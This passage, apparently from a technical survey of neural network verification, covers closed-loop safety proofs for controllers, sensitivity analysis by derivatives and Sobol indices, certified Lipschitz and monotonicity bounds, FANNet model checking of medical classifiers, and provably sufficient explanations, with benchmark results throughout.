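In the earlier loop, x1 is the position of an object, x2 stays fixed, and the environment subtracts y from x1 at each step. Since x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 1, the next position x1 − y lies between −1 and 0. The same holds after every later step, so the object never leaves the box. The plain range 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 is too loose to prove this. It allows any next position from −3 to 1, because it does not capture that y is large only when x1 is large. The linear formula bounds y in terms of x1, so x1 cancels in the subtraction.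 The formula is still too coarse to show that the object comes to rest after one step.

If the environment adds y instead, the next position is at least 2x1, so every object that starts with x1 > 0.5 leaves the box in one step. The enclosure proves that the loop is unsafe for all these starting points, which no single counterexample could do.

Dathathri and colleagues used their outer sets for the cart and pole in a similar way. They showed that if all four measurements are within 0.1 of zero, the pole's angular velocity is at most 0.5 after the next step. They checked that pushing left keeps to this limit from every such state where the outer set allows "left", and likewise for "right", which covers every choice the network can make. The check took 0.124 seconds with a solver that handles the sines and cosines in the pole's motion. For a limit of 0.3, the solver found a starting state that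 leads to an angular velocity of 0.31.

#### Unlimited time

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues aimed for a guarantee with no time limit. For each of the 16,384 cells, they used the local formula and its margin to calculate which cells the aircraft could be in after one time step. These transitions form a graph, a finite state machine for the whole loop. Working backwards from the edge of the runway, they marked every cell from which a path in the graph leads off the runway. An aircraft that starts in any other cell stays on the runway indefinitely, provided the margins hold.

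The aircraft moves during the time step, so the formula has to hold over a larger area than the cell itself. The researchers estimated that area from simulations, then enlarged it until it contained every state they calculated to be reachable.

They compared this with a method that holds the steering command constant between updates and uses only a range for it, not a formula.

| Steering updates | Share of cells proved safe |
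|---|---|
| Once a second | 90% |
| Twice a second | 89% |
| 10 times a second | 76% |
| 100 times a second | 0% |
| Continuous, with local formulas | 84% |
| Continuous, with margins widened by 10% | 83% |

More frequent updates should improve the steering, so the fall to zero is caused by the analysis rather than by how the aircraft behaves. Each update adds some over-approximation, which soon dominates the result at 100 updates a second. The local formulas avoid this by describing the steering throughout the time step. However, the 84% figure depends on margins that were mostly unproved at the time, and it applies to generated images, not photographs of a real runway.

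Engineers can treat the machine's own motion the same way. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) replaces the sine and tangent in the taxiing aircraft's equations with straight lines and adds an interval proved to contain the error.

#### Limited time

No algorithm can decide in every case whether a loop can ever reach a given state when its environment can react in more than one way. Many tools therefore check only a limited time span. For the annual comparison *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four such tools on 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN developers, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the machine, which are polynomials with a proved error interval. Because both are formulas in the same variables, errors can cancel as they did in the example loop. If the result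 is too loose, the tool splits the set of starting states.

These guarantees can be narrow. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's distance from the vehicle ahead. The tools have to prove that the distance remains safe for five seconds after the vehicle ahead brakes. The starting positions vary by up to 20 metres, but each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. A proof for these starting states does not cover a car that starts slightly faster, or anything that happens after the five seconds.

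## Estimating sensitivity by derivatives and sampling

The enclosure x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 1 leaves open how much x2 matters. Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly an output depends on each input, but people use the name for three different questions:

- How fast does the output change when an input moves slightly from its present value?
- What share of the output's variation, averaged over the whole domain, comes from each input?
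- What is the largest change in the output that an input can cause?

For the example, with both inputs uniform on [−1,1] and independent, the answers are as follows:

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at (0.5, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Share of variance, acting alone | 32/35 (91%) | 2/35 (6%) |
| Share of variance, including interaction | 33/35 (94%) | 3/35 (9%) |
| Largest change in y with the other input fixed | 2 | 1 |

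When x1 = 0, the output equals |x2|, so changing x2 alone can move the output from 0 to 1, half of its full range. Yet x2 is irrelevant when judged by the derivative, and it accounts for a small share of the variance.

### Derivatives by backpropagation

Backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, also gives the derivative of an output with respect to every input in one backward pass. It applies the chain rule layer by layer, multiplying the weights by the slope of each activation function. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. With one hidden layer, the result is W₂DW₁, the same matrix that multiplies x in the table of linear regions. The derivative of a ReLU network is therefore constant within each region.

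At (0.5, 0) both neurons are on. Raising x2 slightly raises h1 and lowers h2 by the same amount, so the derivatives of y are (2, 0). They are exact only inside the region where both neurons are on. As x2 rises from 0, y stays at 1 until x2 reaches 0.5, where the second neuron switches off. y then rises with x2, reaching 1.5 at x2 = 1.

The derivative may not exist on the border between regions, so software has to choose a value. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes an R package that uses a slope of 0 when z is exactly 0. At (0, 0), this gives a derivative of 0 for both inputs, although y rises as soon as x1 increases or x2 moves in either direction.

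Derivatives also depend on the inputs' units. Suppose an ACAS Xu score changed equally over the full range of the distance (60,760 ft) and the full range of the intruder's direction (2π radians). Its average derivative would be about 9,700 times as large for the direction as for the distance. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore recommend normalising the inputs first.

In *NNVA*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2019) used derivatives to explore a simulation of how proteins gather on one side of a yeast cell. The simulation has 35 uncalibrated parameters and takes hours to run, so they trained a ReLU network on 3,000 runs to predict the concentration of one protein at 400 points around the cell. At one promising setting, the squared derivatives were largest for two parameters. Lowering one of these by 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, significantly reduced the predicted concentration. The squared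 derivatives show the size of an effect but not its direction, and the ranking may differ at another setting.

### Derivatives over a data set

NeuralSens calculates the derivatives at every point of a data set and reports their mean, standard deviation and root mean square. Pizarroso and colleagues tested it on simulated data where the output was X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise, and a third input, X3, had no effect. For X1 the mean was near 0 and the standard deviation near 2, which indicates a non-linear effect. The derivative for X2 was nearly constant at about −0.5, and the mean and standard deviation for X3 were both close to zero. The mean alone is not enough when a derivative changes sign. In a network that predicts Madrid's electricity demand, the derivative with respect to temperature is negative in cold weather, when people heat their homes, and positive in hot weather, when they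 cool them.

Even the root mean square can hide an input that matters only in a few places. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, replace it with a curve, the generalised mean

(average of |∂y/∂xᵢ|^α)^(1/α),

plotted for α from 1 upwards. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the largest value in the data. Suppose one input has a derivative of 10 at 1% of the points and 0 elsewhere, while another has a derivative of 1 everywhere. Their averages are 0.1 and 1, their root mean squares are equal, and their maxima are 10 and 1. Where the two curves cross depends on how rare and how strong the local effect is.

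The curve still describes only the points in the data. If |x2| were smaller than |x1| at every data point in the example, both neurons would always be on together or off together. The derivative with respect to x2 would then be zero at every data point, and so would the curve.

Networks can predict accurately and still have different derivatives. For example, adding a zigzag 0.001 high, with sides each 0.0001 wide, to a network's output barely affects its predictions, but it adds 10 to the derivative on the rising side and subtracts 10 on the falling side. This contradicts the argument by Pizarroso and colleagues in the NeuralSens paper that networks which predict precisely enough will have the same derivatives, however they were trained.

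### Shares of the output's variance

Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The first-order index of an input is

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y),

where E[y | xᵢ] is the average output when xᵢ has a given value and the other inputs vary. In the example, the average of max(|x1|, |x2|) over x2 is (1 + x1²)/2, so

E[y | x1] = x1 + (1 + x1²)/2 and E[y | x2] = (1 + x2²)/2.

Their variances are 32/90 and 2/90. The variance of y is 35/90, which leaves 1/90 for the interaction, the part that depends on the combination of x1 and x2. Dividing these three variances by 35/90 gives the indices 32/35, 2/35 and 1/35.

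The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

Sᵀᵢ = 1 − Var(E[y | all inputs except xᵢ]) / Var(y).

An input can affect the output even if its first-order index is zero. The function |x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|, which four ReLU neurons can compute, averages to zero over either input when the other is held at any fixed value. Both first-order indices are therefore zero, while both total indices are 1.

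### Estimating the shares by sampling

Exact formulas like these are rarely available, so analysts estimate the indices from runs of the network:

1. Draw two tables of random inputs, A and B, with N rows each.
2. For each input i, copy A and replace column i with the same column of B.
3. Run the network on every row of A, B and the copies.
4. To get the total index of input i, halve the squared difference between the outputs for A and for copy i, average over the rows, and divide by the variance of the output.
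5. To get the first-order index, multiply the output for B by the difference between the outputs for copy i and for A, average over the rows, and divide by the same variance.

Step 4 works because A and the copy differ only in input i. Suppose one row of A is (0.5, 0) and the same row of B is (−0.2, 1). For x2, the row of A gives an output of 1 and the row of the copy gives 1.5, so this row contributes 0.125. Over many rows, the average contribution approaches 1/30, which is 3/35 of the variance. Step 5 relies on B and the copy sharing only input i, so their outputs are related only as far as that input determines them.

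With k inputs this takes N(k + 2) runs. A common version that also estimates the interaction of each pair takes N(2k + 2), the number given in *Efficient emulation of nuclear ground states with neural-network variational Monte Carlo* (2026). The emulator used there in place of the full nuclear calculation can evaluate about 2,000 parameter settings per second.

### A diabetes classifier with eight inputs

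Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, applied the method to a network that predicts whether a patient has diabetes. It has one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons. They trained it on 500 patients, and it classified 82.5% of 200 others correctly. They used 65,536 quasi-random points, which cover the domain more evenly than random ones, and found the largest first-order indices for glucose, body mass index and age. They started with as few as 128 points, but needed a large sample to separate the confidence intervals, even for such a small network.

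They then trained the same architecture on subsets of the inputs:

| Inputs | Accuracy on 200 test patients |
|---|---|
| All eight | 82.5% |
| Glucose, body mass index, age, insulin | about 80% |
| Pregnancies, blood pressure, skin thickness, family history | about 69% |

The first two rows differ by about five patients, too few to show whether the four discarded inputs help. The fall to 69% is much clearer. Retraining tests the indices only indirectly, because a new network can make up for a missing input by using correlated ones.

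Blood pressure and insulin strongly influenced the first hidden layer but had much less influence on the output. The example network behaves similarly. Each input has a first-order index of 0.4 for both h1 and h2, but the effects of x2 on the two neurons mostly cancel when the output adds them.

Miao and Matveev consider the method practically impossible to apply to large image classifiers. With N = 65,536, the version that includes pairwise interactions needs about 1.2 million runs for eight inputs and 400 million for the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph. Other estimators avoid this growth in runs. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimates first-order indices from a single existing sample, and applies this approach to an image classifier on analog hardware with about 200,000 uncertain parameters. It does not cover interactions, which, according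 to its conclusion, are likely to be important in such networks.

### What the shares assume about the inputs

The indices depend on the distribution of inputs as well as the network. If x1 in the example varies only between −0.1 and 0.1, while x2 still covers −1 to 1, the first-order index of x2 rises from 6% to 96%, even though the weights are unchanged. Analysts often sample each input uniformly between its minimum and maximum in the data, so one extreme value can change the ranking. For example, some patients in the diabetes data have a skin thickness of 0, which presumably marks a missing measurement.

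The standard definition also requires independent inputs, as *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026) states. If x2 always equals x1, either input alone determines y, so both first-order ratios are 1 and no longer divide the variance into shares. Sampling correlated inputs as if they were independent avoids this but runs the network on unrealistic cases. For example, the diabetes data include women aged 21 and women with eight pregnancies, and independent sampling would generate 21-year-olds with eight pregnancies.

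*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) addresses cases where only a fixed set of observations is available. The method fits a model to the data and uses it to estimate first-order indices. It also measures how much the predictions depend on having a particular input, given various subsets of the others. Vannucci proves that both estimates converge to the right values, but the guarantee that the second selects the right variables still assumes independence.

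### Which measure suits which decision

A derivative is useful for making small adjustments from a known setting, such as tuning the yeast simulation. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to remove an input; x2 at (0.5, 0) is an example.

Variance shares suit decisions where the average matters, such as which measurement to improve on a limited budget. Learning x1 exactly would remove 91% of the variance in y on average, and learning x2 exactly would remove 6%. The total index is the safer guide for deciding whether to drop an input, because it includes interactions. But dropping an input with a small total index can still cause large individual errors. In the example, fixing x2 at 0 gives an average error of 1/6 but an error of 1 at (0, 1).

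If a sensor may fail or an attacker may control an input, the relevant figure is the largest change in the output that the input can cause. Sampling can only give a lower bound on this change, and an upper bound requires a proof.

### Effects that sampling misses

Like any testing, sampling can reveal a large effect but cannot rule one out. The pair (0, 0) and (0, 1) proves that x2 can change y by at least 1, but the effect may be larger between the sampled points.

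The modified network from the previous section, whose output drops by up to 5 in a strip between x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 0.5001, is an example. A Sobol sequence, which is separate from the Sobol indices despite the shared name, is a list of points that fill a box evenly. The first 16,384 points of the plain sequence all miss the drop, because one falls exactly on the edge at x1 = 0.5 and the next larger value of x1 is about 0.50012. Even perfect Sobol indices would barely reflect the strip. It changes the first-order index of x1 by less than 0.001, although it raises the largest change that x1 can cause from 2 to about 6.

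If an input's total index is exactly zero, a continuous network does not depend on that input anywhere in the sampled domain. An estimate cannot show that the index is exactly zero. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* provides a screening rule for indices that are indistinguishable from zero in a finite sample, but these indices may still be nonzero.

SobolBox, one of the tools in the 2026 verification competition, relies on this kind of search. Ladner and colleagues describe how it runs the network on the points of a Sobol sequence, picks the regions with the most extreme outputs, and uses optimisation to look for still more extreme values there. If it finds a violation, it returns the input as a counterexample, which anyone can check. Otherwise it passes the estimated output range to the SMT solver Z3, and if that range contains no violation, it reports that the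 property holds. Z3's check is exact, but the estimated range may be too narrow, so this verdict is not sound. In the modified network, for example, the slopes around the strip would not lead an optimiser into it. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) describes a similar tool with a different sampling scheme.

SobolBox correctly reported that a property holds in 204 queries. It also gave two wrong answers, presumably false "holds" verdicts, since both were on image-generating networks where other tools found counterexamples. The error rate is low, but a user cannot tell which verdicts are wrong. The search also missed many violations. On the sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, it found 203 counterexamples, while the derivative-guided attack in SuperSimple found 662.

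On the ACAS Xu networks, SobolBox correctly reported 115 of the 139 true properties, taking over a minute for each. PyRAT, using a graphics processor, proved all 139, usually within a few seconds each.

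## Proving bounds on sensitivity

Sampling showed that x2 can change the example network's output by 1. To prove that x2 can never change the output by more than 1, we need a bound that holds for every pair of inputs. The tools from earlier sections can supply such bounds, but an abstraction that is sound for the output's value may still be misleading about how much the output changes.

### What an abstraction has to preserve

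The example network's output never exceeds 2, so the constant 2 is a sound upper bound. A constant does not respond to its inputs, so anyone measuring sensitivity on this abstraction would conclude that neither input matters. Liu and colleagues' method of freezing neurons can have the same effect. On [0,1]², freezing both hidden neurons replaces the network with the constant 3. One-sided abstractions can also overstate sensitivity. On the same square, the merged network 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) rises by 2 when x2 goes from 0 to 1, while the original rises by at most 1.

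A claim about sensitivity compares two outputs, so it needs an upper limit for one and a lower limit for the other. If L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x) for every input x, then moving from x to x′ raises the output by at most

U(x′) − L(x).

Exchanging x and x′ bounds how far y can fall. For the enclosure x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 1, with x1 held fixed, the difference is (x1 + 1) − x1 = 1. Changing x2 alone therefore never moves y by more than 1, which is the exact maximum. Ladner and Althoff's reduced network has upper and lower bounds built in, so it also supports such proofs. On [0,1]², the reduced network is ReLU(x1 + x2) + [0, 1], which shows that changing x2 alone moves y by at most 2.

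The enclosure is much less useful for small changes. It still allows y to move by 1 when x2 moves by only 0.01, because each of the two outputs may lie anywhere in the band. Proving a limit on the change in y that shrinks with the change in x2 requires either bounds on the derivatives or an abstraction that covers both inputs together.

### Bounds on derivatives

Let d1 and d2 be the slopes of the two ReLUs, 1 for on and 0 for off. Then

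∂y/∂x1 = d1 + d2 and ∂y/∂x2 = d1 − d2.

If we don't know which neurons are on, we can let d1 and d2 each range from 0 to 1. The derivative of y with respect to x1 then lies in [0,2], and the derivative with respect to x2 lies in [−1,1]. These bounds also limit the change in y between any two inputs in the box, because the straight path between them crosses a finite number of linear regions and the total change is the sum of the changes along the pieces. So if x2 moves by 0.01 and x1 stays fixed, y moves by at most 0.01.

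For large changes in x2, the enclosure gives a tighter bound than the derivative. When x2 moves from −1 to 1, the derivative bound allows y to change by 2, but the enclosure allows a change of only 1. Together, the two bounds prove that y changes by no more than x2 does, and never by more than 1. Neither limit can be improved.

A smaller input set makes more neurons stable, which tightens the bounds. On [0,1]², x1 + x2 is positive everywhere except at the corner (0, 0), so d1 is 1. The derivatives then lie in [1,2] and [0,1]. Neither interval contains a negative number, which proves that y is non-decreasing in both inputs on this square.

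#### Certified Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant K summarises such bounds in one number: the output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. The constant is certified if there is a proof that it holds. Its value depends on how we measure distance, which here is the largest change in any one input, as in the definition of local robustness. There are several ways to calculate K for the example:

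- Multiply the layers' largest magnifications. A layer magnifies a change by at most the largest sum of absolute weights into any of its neurons, which is 2 for both layers, and a ReLU never magnifies a change. This gives K = 4.
- Add up the largest absolute derivative for each input. This gives K = 2 + 1 = 3.
- Add up the absolute derivatives separately for each activation pattern. The sums are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so K = 2, which is exact.

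The second calculation is too high because it takes x1's derivative from the pattern with both neurons on and x2's from a pattern with only one on, although no single pattern has both values.

A Lipschitz constant K gives a quick proof of local robustness. At (0.5, 0.25) the output y is 1, and the class stays "high" as long as y is above 0.5. The output has to fall by 0.5 to reach that threshold, so the class can't change within a distance of 0.5/K from that point.

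| Calculation | K | Distance proved safe at (0.5, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the layers | 4 | 0.125 |
| Largest derivative for each input | 3 | 0.167 |
| Each pattern separately | 2 | 0.25 |

With the crudest constant, we can prove a safe distance of only 0.125, half the true distance of 0.25. Multiplying the layers' constants takes almost no computation, but the bound gets looser with depth. If each of seven layers could triple a change, K would be 2,187, even if no input activated all the worst connections at once.

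Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is at least as hard as ordinary verification. We can check whether the network's output y ever exceeds c by adding a final neuron that computes ReLU(y − c) and running the new network on any input. If the neuron outputs 0 on that input, then y never exceeds c if and only if the new network's Lipschitz constant is 0.

Derivative bounds capture an effect however narrow it is. In the modified network from the previous sections, 16,384 sample points missed an output drop of up to 5 between x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 0.5001. Allowing each neuron to be either on or off gives bounds of −200,000 and 200,002 on the network's derivative with respect to x1. The true extremes are −99,999 and 100,002, so the bounds are loose by a factor of about two, but they still show that a steep slope is possible.

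### Following two copies at once

A two-copy query lets the user specify exactly how the two inputs may differ. To get a useful bound from it, a tool has to track the differences between the copies rather than bound each copy separately. In the example, each copy's output lies between 0 and 2, so separate bounds show only that the outputs differ by at most 2, however close the inputs are.

Write Δ for a value in the second copy minus the same value in the first. Linear layers act on differences with the same weights, so

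Δz1 = Δx1 + Δx2 and Δz2 = Δx1 − Δx2.

The ReLU never decreases and its slope is at most 1, so each Δh lies between 0 and Δz. Take the earlier query with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, which asks whether two inputs within 0.1 of each other can have outputs more than 0.2 apart. Both Δz1 and Δz2 lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and the methods from the section on bounds give the following limits:

| Method | Limit on each Δh | Limit on Δy |
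|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Linear bounds | Δz/2 + 0.1 | Δx1 + 0.2, at most 0.3 |
| Splitting on whether each z rises or falls | Δz if z rises, 0 if it falls | 0.2 |

In the last row, if both sums rise, Δy is at most Δz1 + Δz2 = 2Δx1, which is at most 0.2. If only one rises, Δy is at most that sum's Δz, which is also at most 0.2. If neither rises, y doesn't rise. Exchanging the two copies in this argument shows that y can't fall by more than 0.2 either, so the query is UNSAT. The three limits are 0.1 times the three Lipschitz constants above because both calculations make the same approximations about the slopes.

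On real networks, two-copy proofs have been much harder than single-copy ones, and Reluplex managed global robustness only on small networks. Newer tools are better equipped. Ladner and colleagues include a description of PyRAT in which its developers credit zonotopes that track relations between inputs and networks for its ability to handle these queries. The closest large test is the 2026 benchmark on isomorphic ACAS Xu networks:

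| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 12 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 18 |

This is good evidence that tools can now analyse two networks of this size together, but weaker evidence about sensitivity. The queries compare two different networks, and no published description gives the size of the input region each query covers.

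### Monotonicity proofs

We need only the sign of the change to prove monotonicity. The derivative bound [0,2] proves that the example's output never falls as x1 rises, anywhere in the box. The bound [−1,1] for x2 doesn't show whether the output is monotone in x2, because the negative values may come from an activation pattern that never occurs.

This happens in the half of the box where x2 ≥ 0. Both neurons are unstable there, so the bound on the derivative remains [−1, 1]. But the derivative is −1 only when h2 alone is on, which requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0, so x2 < 0. Splitting on whether each neuron is on or off shows that no input in this half meets these conditions, which proves that y never falls there as x2 rises. In the other half, some inputs do meet them, and y falls from 1 to 0 between (0, −1) and (0, 0).

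None of the 50 properties in the 2026 monotonic ACAS Xu benchmark holds, and CORA refuted 47 of them. The queries cover 31 networks, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. The results don't show how serious the violations are, because a plain monotonicity query doesn't distinguish a score that moves the wrong way by 0.001 from one that moves by 1,000. Adding a tolerance ε, so that only falls of more than ε count, would measure the severity. For x2 in the example, the query becomes UNSAT at ε = 1.

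Tools have proved monotonicity for other networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of networks for computer systems, each with between 33,000 and 37 million parameters. Its 194 queries include monotonicity queries for the database estimators mentioned earlier and for networks that choose the bit rate of a video stream. α,β-CROWN proved all 194, and PyRAT proved 163.

Another benchmark uses three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component. Its 62 queries cover monotonicity, robustness and output range. Seven tools settled all of them, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The monotonicity queries shift inputs by 5% to 20% from a given test point, so the monotonicity proofs are local and would not rule out a violation starting from a different sensor reading.

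### The smallest change that flips a class

For a classifier, the size of a change in the output often matters less than whether the class changes. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu measure a feature's sensitivity by the smallest change to that feature alone that changes the prediction. The smaller this change, the higher the sensitivity. They use Marabou to search for it and to prove that no smaller change alters the prediction. They also recommend an asymmetric version with separate limits for increases and decreases.

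At (0.5, 0.25) in the example, lowering x1 by 0.25 changes the class from "high" to "low", and no smaller decrease does. Raising x1 never changes the class. Changing x2 never changes it either, because y is at least 1 whenever x1 is 0.5. These results cover changes to one feature at a time, so the class might still change when several features change together.

The same method also works when only the worst mistakes need to be ruled out. Grese and Pasareanu give the example of a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. An engineer could prove that no small change makes the network label a fast reaction as slow, while still accepting some confusion between neighbouring classes.

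### FANNet and noise in medical data

In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) studied sensitivity with a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach for one that violates a property. A feed-forward network has no states, so their model derives them from the noise added to the input. It has one initial state, plus one state for every combination of noise values and output class. With n noise combinations and C classes, the model has 1 + nC states and nC(nC + 1) transitions. For example, if two inputs can each receive noise of 0 or 1 and there are two classes, then n = 4 and the model has nine states and 72 transitions. Hidden neurons do not appear as states, although the model still calculates their values.

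The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. Translate the network into the language of the model checker nuXmv, and check that without noise the translation classifies the test inputs as expected.
2. Take a correctly classified test input and let each of its values change by a whole percentage, up to a generous limit.
3. Ask nuXmv whether any combination of changes alters the class, and lower the limit until none does.
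4. To study sensitivity, collect many counterexamples by excluding each one after it appears and running nuXmv again.

#### The leukaemia classifier

The case study was a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia from the activity of five genes, selected from 7,129 measurements per patient. It has six input nodes, 20 hidden neurons and two outputs. The sixth input node is presumably a constant that replaces the biases. Naseer and colleagues trained the network on 38 patients, and it classified 32 of 34 others correctly. For all 32, noise of up to ±11% left the class unchanged.

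Naseer (2024), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, gives the results for each patient, and they vary widely:

| Noise limit | Patients whose class cannot change, of 32 |
|---|---|
| ±11% | 32 |
| ±20% | 29 |
| ±30% | 27 |
| ±40% | 24 |

None of the counterexamples had positive noise at the input labelled i5, which suggests that raising that value is harmless. At i2, more counterexamples had positive noise than negative, so the network seems more vulnerable to increases there. Naseer and colleagues suggest reserving the most expensive measurements for the sensitive inputs.

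That recommendation needs stronger evidence than a collection of counterexamples. The researchers did not try to find them all, so a counterexample with positive noise at i5 may exist. They also added noise to every input at once, so it is hard to tell which input was responsible. In the example network, one counterexample within 0.3 of (0.5, 0.25) is (0.2, 0.1), where both inputs have fallen, but changing x2 alone can never change the class from that starting point. Grese and Pasareanu's one-feature query would settle both questions for the leukaemia network, and it should be easy with only 20 hidden neurons.

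In the FANNet experiment, every error was a case of the rarer type of leukaemia classified as the more common type, which made up about 70% of the training data. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in the data. A heart-disease network trained on classes split 55 to 45 showed a milder bias, which fits that explanation, but two networks with different data can't establish the cause.

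#### What whole percentages leave out

The ±11% result assumes that noise comes in whole percentages, so noise of 3.5% is outside the guarantee. Suppose that FANNet checks the modified example network at (0.5, 0.25) with noise of up to ±1%. It tests x1 at 0.495, 0.5 and 0.505, where the class is "high", and reports no counterexample. However, at x1 = 0.50005, a change of 0.01%, the output is about −4 and the class is "low". Relative noise also leaves an input of exactly zero unchanged, however large the percentage.

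For noise in whole percentages, running the network on every combination gives the same guarantee as model checking. Five genes with 23 possible noise values each give 6.4 million combinations per patient, which is manageable for such a small network. When Naseer compared the two approaches on noise ranges up to ±7%, exhaustive testing was faster, although its running time grew more steeply as the range widened. A verifier that treats the noise as a real number, such as Marabou, would also cover fractional percentages.

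#### FANNet+

*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) reduces the size of the model by representing noise as a bounded variable instead of listing its values. All states with the same class then merge, leaving 1 + C states for a network with C classes. A two-class network therefore needs three states whatever the noise range. Listing the noise values required 163 states for a heart-disease network with four noisy inputs and ±1% noise, and 388,963 for ±10%.

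The new version, FANNet+, gave the same answers up to 8,000 times faster. At the largest noise range tested, the average time for the leukaemia network fell from about 2.4 hours to less than a second. For the heart-disease network it fell from over 24 hours to 15 seconds.

The heart-disease network has 622 parameters and classified 36 of 42 test patients correctly. Its noise tolerance is that of its most vulnerable patient, which is below 1%, but 31 of the 36 correct classifications withstood noise of ±2%, and 23 withstood ±10%. In the counterexamples, no input was sensitive to noise in only one direction, unlike i5 in the leukaemia network.

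The 2023 paper also reports that FANNet+ can handle networks with about 80 times as many parameters, which matches the ratio between ACAS Xu and the leukaemia network. For ACAS Xu properties, however, FANNet+ searches only part of the input region, so it cannot prove that a property holds. It either checks points on a regular grid or fixes some inputs at random values and lets the others vary. Counterexamples found in this way are real, so Naseer describes the second method as sound but incomplete.

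### Provable explanations

A sufficient explanation of a classification is a set of inputs that, when fixed at their current values, guarantees the class whatever values the other inputs take. It is minimal if removing any one input breaks the guarantee. In the example, fixing x1 at 0.5 guarantees "high" for every x2. Fixing x2 at 0.25 does not, because y is 0 when x1 is −1. The minimal explanation of the classification at (0.5, 0.25) is therefore x1 alone.

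*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) describes the usual way to find a set of inputs that guarantees the predicted class when held fixed. The method starts with all inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, a verifier checks whether the class can now change. If the class cannot change, the input stays free. Otherwise, the input is fixed again as part of the explanation. A digit image with 784 pixels takes 784 queries, and the queries become harder as more pixels are freed.

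The result is minimal but not always the smallest possible. Suppose A, B and C are all true, and the network outputs "high" if A is true or if B and C are both true. If the algorithm frees A first, it has to keep B and C. A different order would have kept only A.

#### Finding explanations on a merged network

Bassan and colleagues speed up the search by merging neurons with Ladner and Althoff's method. The merged network outputs an interval for each class. A set is sufficient on this network if the lower limit for the predicted class is at least as high as the upper limit for every other class. Because the intervals contain the original network's outputs, a set that is sufficient on the merged network is also sufficient on the original.

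If the check fails, the algorithm uses the same kind of refinement loop as Elboher and colleagues. A real counterexample means that the input has to stay in the explanation, and a spurious one leads to another attempt on a larger network. In the paper's worked example, a network with three inputs and three hidden neurons predicts class 2 for the input (0, 1, 1), and each free input can range from 0 to 1. (The merge in this illustration is simplified and would not be sound in general.)

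| Fixed inputs | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | all three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| 3 only | all three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| 3 only | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

The smallest network is enough to free input 1, but freeing input 2 requires one refinement. Bassan and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with the same minimal set as the ordinary search on the original network. The intermediate sets it produces are larger than necessary but already sufficient, so a user can stop early.

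#### Results on images

The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with CORA as the verifier. Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the ordinary search and with two heuristics, Anchors and SIS, which judge sufficiency by sampling. Each cell gives the share of explanations that were really sufficient and the average time per image:

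| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Search on the original network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| Search with merging and refinement | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Merging cut the time by 36% to 56%, although a traffic sign still took almost three hours on average. On MNIST, the proofs were faster than SIS. The heuristics' low scores show that some change to the free pixels breaks their explanations, but such changes may be rare, since the heuristics use samples to assess explanations.

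With a time limit, merging also gave smaller explanations, because the search could free more pixels before time ran out. On MNIST, with 100 seconds per image, the average fell from 409 pixels to 204. Refining the network gradually worked better than keeping it at one size. A network fixed at 10% of its original size left 507 pixels in the explanation, one at 50% left 286, and one at 90% left 373. The smallest network was too imprecise for the search to free many pixels, while the largest took too long per query.

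These guarantees all hold only if the free pixels change by a limited amount, so a pixel outside the explanation may still matter if it changes more. The limit also determines how informative the explanation is. At (0.5, 0.25) in the example, the class stays "high" if both inputs can change by up to 0.2. The minimal explanation is then the empty set, which shows only that the network is locally robust. If the limit is 0.3, x1 has to be fixed. An explanation is therefore hard to interpret without the limit used to compute it.

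As in the earlier experiments on reduction, the speedup is relative to CORA alone and may not carry over to faster verifiers.

### Whether worst-case bounds are too loose or too local

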